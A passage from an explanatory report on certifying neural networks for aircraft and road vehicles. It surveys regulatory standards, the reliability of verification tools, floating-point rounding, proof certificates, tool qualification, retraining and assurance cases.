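For a network that estimates braking distance, a sensitivity requirement might limit the change in the estimate to 40 metres for a change of 1 metre per second in landing speed. The applicant would have to show that the installed network meets this limit. A prover could check it for every speed in the operating domain, or a tester could sample speeds. The FAA's list does not specify which of these methods the agency would accept, or whether 40 metres is the right limit.

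The FAA's interest in the finished product also explains its main concern about ED-324, which is that the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the model that will fly. EASA is mainly concerned about timing, because it needs the standard for its own rulemaking. A manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence until the authorities agree on a common standard.

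### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a faulty chip or a programming error. A neural network that processes camera images can miss a pedestrian in a wheelchair even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers test the known hazardous scenarios and improve the system until the remaining risk is acceptable. They then look for unknown ones, for example through long road tests or randomised simulation. The standard suggests verification methods for sensors, algorithms and the integrated vehicle, but leaves the manufacturer to set and justify the acceptance criteria. For example, if the manufacturer chooses to accept one hazardous event in 10 million kilometres,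 the 3/p formula gives a test of 30 million kilometres without such an event.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. A PAS (publicly available specification) is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. This one covers safety requirements for AI components, the data used to build them, their verification, and monitoring after release. It links this work to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which still apply to the vehicle. The developer has to argue that the evidence is sufficient, and there is no general maximum error rate for a network.

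UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. It contains long lists of hazards, techniques and common mistakes, and the developer must address each item or explain why it doesn't apply. An independent assessor checks the safety case. The standard covers everything from learned components to the vehicle in traffic, but sets no pass or fail criteria for safety. Two manufacturers could do very different amounts of testing and both comply, if each could justify its choice.

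### Functional safety and robustness

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a companion to IEC 61508 on AI, sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing functional-safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II requires additional methods to achieve the necessary properties, and developers can identify those methods. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known. A network that copies a complete table arguably belongs in Class II, because engineers can check every entry.

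TR 5469 discusses testing of models, architectures with conventional backups, and trials of whole systems in simulation and in the real world. As a technical report, it can inform developers but cannot impose requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts, the first of which covers requirements.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, mainly at the unit level. Part 1, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, from stating a robustness property to choosing a technique and interpreting the result. It does not specify how large the permitted changes to an input should be or for what share of inputs robustness must be proved.

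### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Developers must define metrics and probability thresholds in advance and test the systems against them, but the Act doesn't specify threshold values. Its requirements apply to the AI system as a whole and don't divide verification into levels such as unit and integration.

More specific requirements should come from harmonised standards. If a product follows one, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards but missed the original deadline. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. That month, the two bodies also adopted measures to speed up the work, aiming to finish by the end of 2026.

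The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the system, as the European Commission noted in its proposal to amend the Act. The European Parliament (2026) adopted amendments to that proposal in March, and the final law, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), it postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety laws.

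The EU AI Act's detailed requirements don't apply directly to aircraft and cars, but the EU has to take those requirements into account when it writes rules for each sector. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step towards doing this for aviation.

### Methods at each level

In the table, "required" means a developer who follows the document must use a particular kind of test or proof. "Suggested" means the document offers methods to choose from, and "silent" means it names none specifically for neural networks. None of the published documents sets a general numerical pass mark for a network at any level.

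| Document | Unit | Integration | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Testing required, formal methods suggested | Testing required, formal methods expected for conversion | Silent, relies on ARP4754B |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Suggested | Required for software and hardware items, through DO-178C and DO-254 | Silent, relies on ARP4754B |
| FAA, case by case | Silent, but names characteristics to demonstrate | Silent | Silent, relies on existing rules |
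| ISO 21448 | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Suggested | Suggested | Silent, relies on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 |
| UL 4600 | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods required | Silent | Silent |
| EU AI Act | Silent | Silent | Testing required |

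## What keeps certification bodies from accepting the evidence that exists?

Since the rules set no general pass mark, a certification body has to judge each developer's evidence itself. If a developer submits a thousand proofs about a network that estimates braking distance, the assessor needs to know whether the prover is reliable, whether a thousand proofs are enough, whether they apply to the version that will fly, and how much they add to the test results. These questions have partial answers, but no standard settles any of them for neural networks.

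### Errors in provers

Provers are large programs that contain mistakes. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 58 for nnenum, and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN. The count includes claimed violations without a valid counterexample, so not all of them are false proofs. Agate, an early-stage prover, had 955 incorrect results, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples.

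A low count of incorrect results doesn't establish soundness either. The program SobolBox samples a network's outputs and returns "proved" if the samples suggest that the property holds. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. The organisers nevertheless credited it with 204 "proved" answers and recorded only two incorrect results of any kind.

Competitions between provers can count a false proof as correct because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. When two provers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a counterexample, and if nobody finds one, the other's proof is accepted. In 2023, the prover Marabou reported proofs for every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, and the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

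Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks with known counterexamples. For each counterexample, they chose an input near the edge of the permitted region and trained the network to get that input wrong and nearby inputs right. They kept only the counterexamples that strong adversarial attacks failed to find, which left 206 in 26 networks. If a prover declares a property proved when one of these counterexamples violates it, the prover has made a mistake.

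α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave 10 false proofs with one of their two splitting methods. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, although neither could handle the transformers. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a software library that both use, which wrongly assumed that the windows in an averaging layer always lie side by side. The library's developers have since corrected this, but an assessor who checked one tool's result with the other could have received the same wrong answer twice.

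SAT ReLU, the benchmark of 3-SAT problems turned into networks, also has known answers. Half of its 100 problems have a solution and half don't, so it includes both true and false properties. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers to settle disputes in future competitions.

Such benchmarks are useful for exposing bugs but can't show that none remain. By the 3/p formula, avoiding all 206 traps shows only that a prover wrongly "proves" fewer than about 1.5% of similar properties. The networks are also tiny, with inputs of 10 numbers or images of 5 by 5 pixels. Developers may also know what to expect. Zhou and colleagues had mixed in properties without planted counterexamples so that developers couldn't assume there was one, but according to Kaulen and colleagues, every property in the 2025 competition's version had a counterexample.

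### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Even a prover without bugs usually analyses a network as if its arithmetic were exact, while the product rounds its numbers. Szász and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this difference by adding a sum whose result depends on how the computer rounds, and using the result to make the network behave well in one environment and badly in another. Their networks misled every prover they tested.

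Rounding matters much less in networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a simple type of robustness check. It relies on a limit L on how fast the lead of the best answer can shrink as the input changes. The answer is safe against all changes up to size ε if

lead > L × ε.

If the lead is 3 and L is 5, for example, a change of 0.3 shrinks the lead by at most 1.5, so it cannot overturn the answer.

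Murray examined a program that performs this check. Other researchers had formally verified the program, and it makes no rounding errors itself. On three normally trained image networks, Murray found false guarantees only for changes of about two millionths or less, which are too small to matter. A search of the test images found no false guarantees for changes of the usual sizes.

Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit-reading network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but a computer loses many of a small number's digits when it adds a million and later subtracts it. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found a permitted change that altered the network's answer. A similarly altered network for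 colour photographs had 370 false guarantees, 7.9% of the total issued.

The original program can't distinguish the altered networks from the normal ones because it doesn't account for rounding. Murray's replacement also calculates the largest possible rounding error and requires a correspondingly larger lead. It rejected every guarantee that the search had refuted and takes only milliseconds per image. So the gap can be closed for some networks, but the method covers only fully connected ones, and the program that applies it is unverified.

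Rounding also causes disputes over counterexamples. Suppose a property requires y ≤ 0.6 for every input x up to 1, and y is exactly 0.6 at x = 1. Earlier competitions tolerated small violations of the constraints, so one prover could return x = 1.00005 as a counterexample while another correctly proved the property. Both results could be accepted as correct.

In 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within its limits and ran the network on that input with a fixed version of a reference program. If the output violated the property, the counterexample counted as valid, and any other prover's claimed proof of the property counted as wrong. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the prover that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but the result could not be used against other provers. A certification body would need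 a similar rule, preferably with the flight computer as the reference.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A prover that reports a violation supplies a counterexample, but the answer "proved" normally comes without evidence, as Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. Verifying the prover's own code would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Instead, the prover can write down its proof as a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

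For example, the two-input network used to explain provers has the output y = a − 2b, where a = ReLU(z), b = ReLU(z − 0.5) and z lies between −1 and 1. A certificate for the claim that y never exceeds 0.6 would record the split at z = 0 and, for the half where z is positive, the inequalities b ≥ 0 and b ≥ z − 0.5. Adding them gives 2b ≥ z − 0.5, so y = z − 2b is at most 0.5.

The prover may have tried many splits and inequalities before it found these. The checker only has to do the additions and confirm that the two cases cover all values of z.

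*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a prover that produces certificates in a standard format for an independent checker. More than 99% of its certificates passed the check. PICID answered one query incorrectly, and the certificate for that query showed which steps might have caused the error, which is what an assessor would want from a certificate.

However, PICID's certificates don't cover the way it simplifies each problem before starting the proof. The independent checker uses exact arithmetic, but nobody has formally verified it. Isac and colleagues know of only one formally verified checker for such proofs, and it is limited to small networks. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic. PICID's certificates also concern the exact network, so they can expose a prover's mistakes but not a difference between the exact network and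 the installed one.

The size of certificates is another difficulty. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a way to shrink them by 37 to 82%, but some may be unavoidably long. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that a method that always produced short certificates would settle a major open problem by proving that NP equals coNP. Some techniques that make provers fast are also hard to document in detail. Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition.

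### Qualifying the tools

Aviation already has a procedure for tools that may contain mistakes. DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool that replaces or automates a required step if nobody checks its output. The companion standard DO-330 describes how to do this at five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A code generator needs one of the stricter levels because it can put an error into the aircraft. A verification tool can only miss an error, so it needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the software is at assurance level A or B and the developer also relies on the tool to skip other checks.

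For a network at level C or D, a prover would therefore need only TQL-5. The developer has to state what the tool must do and show that it does so in its intended use, but doesn't need evidence of how its makers wrote it. One requirement is that the prover must never declare a false property proved. SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU already provide tests for this, but it is unclear how many tests an authority would want. Certificates may offer an easier route. If a qualified checker confirms every proof, the developer has a good argument that the prover itself needs no qualification.

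EASA applies similar reasoning to training software. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers must qualify training tools if they claim credit for them, but the preferred approach is to rely on the tools as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model.

### How much evidence is enough?

Even if the assessor trusts every proof, no accepted rule converts the results into the measure used in aviation's safety limits. Those limits apply to failures per flight hour, while a prover produces a certified accuracy or a robustness radius.

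Imagine a camera network with a certified accuracy of 99.9%, far above the 66% of the best network in the competition's benchmark on certified training. It processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, so it handles about 36 images an hour for which no proof rules out an error. For a major failure, the kind associated with level C, a common limit is one in 100,000 flight hours. If h is the probability that one of these unproved images leads to a failure, the system meets the limit only if

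36 × h ≤ 0.00001,

which means that at most one unproved image in 3.6 million may lead to a failure.

The certified accuracy gives no information about h. If the unproved images are scattered and a tracker bridges the gaps, h could be practically zero, but a single flight could be enough for a failure if they all come from the same fog bank. To establish h by testing, the developer would need nearly 11 million independent unproved images without a failure. Only one image in a thousand is unproved, so the camera would have to record for about 34 years, even if consecutive images were independent.

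The calculation also assumes that the proofs cover every disturbance to the other images. A proof for shifts of two colour steps doesn't cover a raindrop on the lens. If raindrops or glare affect 1% of images, no proof applies to a further 360 images an hour.

A robustness radius is easier to convert into a failure probability when the network has few inputs. Suppose a proof shows that a braking-distance estimate stays safe as long as the measured landing speed is within 1 metre per second of the true speed. If the sensor's manufacturer has shown that larger errors occur in one landing in a million, the developer can use that figure directly. For a camera, nobody has a figure for how often an image will differ from a tested one by more than a given amount.

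Certification bodies don't need such a conversion for ordinary software, because they judge it by the tasks its developer has completed. They could adopt a similar convention for networks, such as a minimum radius for each level. But it would at first be little more than a guess, because it would lack the decades of service that support the conventions for ordinary software.

### What survives retraining?

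Retraining, even to correct a single fault, turns each earlier proof into a proof about a network that no longer exists. The steps of the proof may still be useful, though. In the small example, suppose retraining changes the weight of 2 in y = a − 2b. The developer can try the old certificate, with the same split and the same two inequalities, on the new network:

| New weight | Limit on y from the old steps | True maximum of y | Result for y ≤ 0.6 |
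|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.525 | 0.5 | The old steps still prove it |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | True, but needs a new proof |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.75 | False |

Incremental provers automate this. The method in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts from the splits that worked for the old network instead of searching from the beginning, but it requires the new network to have the same architecture. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the results of individual cases. Most of these results are likely to carry over after a small change, but many don't after a large one, and trying to reuse them may even take extra time.

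A developer can also prepare for retraining by proving a property for a range of weights. In the example, the old steps give y ≤ 0.525 for every weight from 1.9 to 2.1, so retraining within that range needs no new proof. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes this approach for whole networks. A wider range allows larger changes but loosens the limits. An ACAS Xu network has 13,300 weights and biases, and retraining could change all of them at once.

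None of this helps with flight hours, which the developer has to collect again. Some evidence can lapse even if the weights stay the same. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that under EASA's guidance, a change to the computer or software platform requires an analysis of which objectives the developer has to assess again, and that the earlier approval doesn't carry over automatically.

### Putting the evidence together

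A developer ends up with proofs about small regions, test statistics, a comparison between the trained and installed networks, and results from simulation. An assurance case, of which the safety case for road vehicles is one kind, joins them into an argument. It begins with a claim about the product, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. For a car that must stop for pedestrians, the smaller claims might be:

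- The camera network detects every pedestrian within 40 metres in less than half a second.
- Sensor noise doesn't change its answers.
- The installed program behaves like the network that the engineers tested.
- The planner orders braking as soon as it receives a detection.
- The brakes stop the car within the remaining distance.

The developer must also argue that these claims together are enough. This argument is often the hardest part to check, because an assessor has to notice what is missing. The list above, for example, has no claim about a camera that keeps sending the same picture. The committee behind the aviation draft on machine learning drew on two documents that use such arguments, UL 4600 and the University of York's AMLAS guide.

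Safety engineers disagree about whether to put numbers on their confidence in such an argument. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the five claims. If the doubts are independent, the assessor's confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If the doubts never overlap, it is 75%, and if they all have the same cause, it is 95%. Supporters argue that the calculation shows how doubts add up and which claim most needs better evidence.

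Very strict targets are also hard to justify when the argument for meeting them might be wrong. Suppose a developer argues that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and the true rate is once in 10,000 hours. The expected failure rate is then at least once in a million hours, a thousand times the target. More evidence for the individual claims doesn't help unless it reduces that 1%.

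Critics object that nobody can measure the 1%. The 95% from a statistical test describes how rarely the test would pass a system that misses its target, while an engineer's 95% is a personal judgement. Multiplying the two gives a precise-looking result without a clear meaning. The calculation also leaves out any claim missing from the argument. The objection is strong against using the result as a pass mark but weaker against using it to compare two versions of the same argument.

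### Waiting for each other

Better methods alone wouldn't remove the delay, because regulators and manufacturers are partly waiting for each other. Bezzecchi and colleagues at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace report that one of EASA's conditions for recognising the joint industry standard is that it reflects a wide range of industry practice, drawn from multiple use cases and current certification projects. But they also warn that without a common process like the one the standard would provide, duplicated certification work would probably make the technology too expensive to use.

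Lack of experience has a similar effect. EASA excludes networks from levels A and B partly because there is so little operational experience with them, and the exclusion prevents anyone from gaining it at those levels. The FAA suggests starting with experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. By the 3/p formula, supporting a claim of at most one failure in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year could complete in a year. The usual limit for hazardous failures, which are associated with level B, is one in 10 million hours, and the same fleet would need a century to support that claim. Service history could therefore help considerably at level C but much less above it.

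Assessors have also had few chances to learn, because few networks have reached them, and judging a prover's results takes specialist knowledge. Ladner and colleagues' report describes the minimal prover SuperSimple as an indication of what non-experts can achieve. SuperSimple solved only about half as many regular instances as the winner, so an assessor who can run only simple tools would have to take many of a developer's proofs on trust.

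Some of the evidence may be unavailable because it belongs to a supplier. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that proof by solver requires complete access to a network's architecture and weights. A manufacturer that buys a camera system may receive only the installed program. Certificates like PICID's don't solve this, because the checker needs the network's equations, which contain the weights. EASA also wants documentation that traces each model back to the raw data. A supplier that started from someone else's pre-trained network may not have this.

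### Are the existing processes good enough?

Vidot and colleagues find that current standards give too little guidance on how to show that a neural network complies with the European rule for aircraft systems. They summarise the rule as requiring these systems to perform their intended function safely under all foreseeable conditions, and they expect no change to it for networks trained before use.

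The FAA prefers to keep existing processes and add new methods only where the old ones are clearly insufficient. Bezzecchi and colleagues think this can work if the applicant supplies strong data and analysis, and they cite the Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes as evidence. EASA holds that machine learning needs a different kind of assurance, directed at the data and the learning process. Bezzecchi and colleagues credit the FAA's approach with practical results but still want a common standard with processes made for machine learning.

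The case for using existing processes is strongest at level D, where DO-178C does not require low-level requirements or code coverage, which are what a network is least able to provide. The altitude network also had a conventional algorithm to supply reference answers and a pilot to judge its advice, so the approach agreed for it is a weak precedent for a network that must recognise pedestrians or runways.

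At level C, both requirements apply. But a single test can achieve full structural coverage of a network, so a developer could meet that objective without learning anything about the network's behaviour. An authority that accepted this would be following the existing process but losing the protection it was meant to provide.
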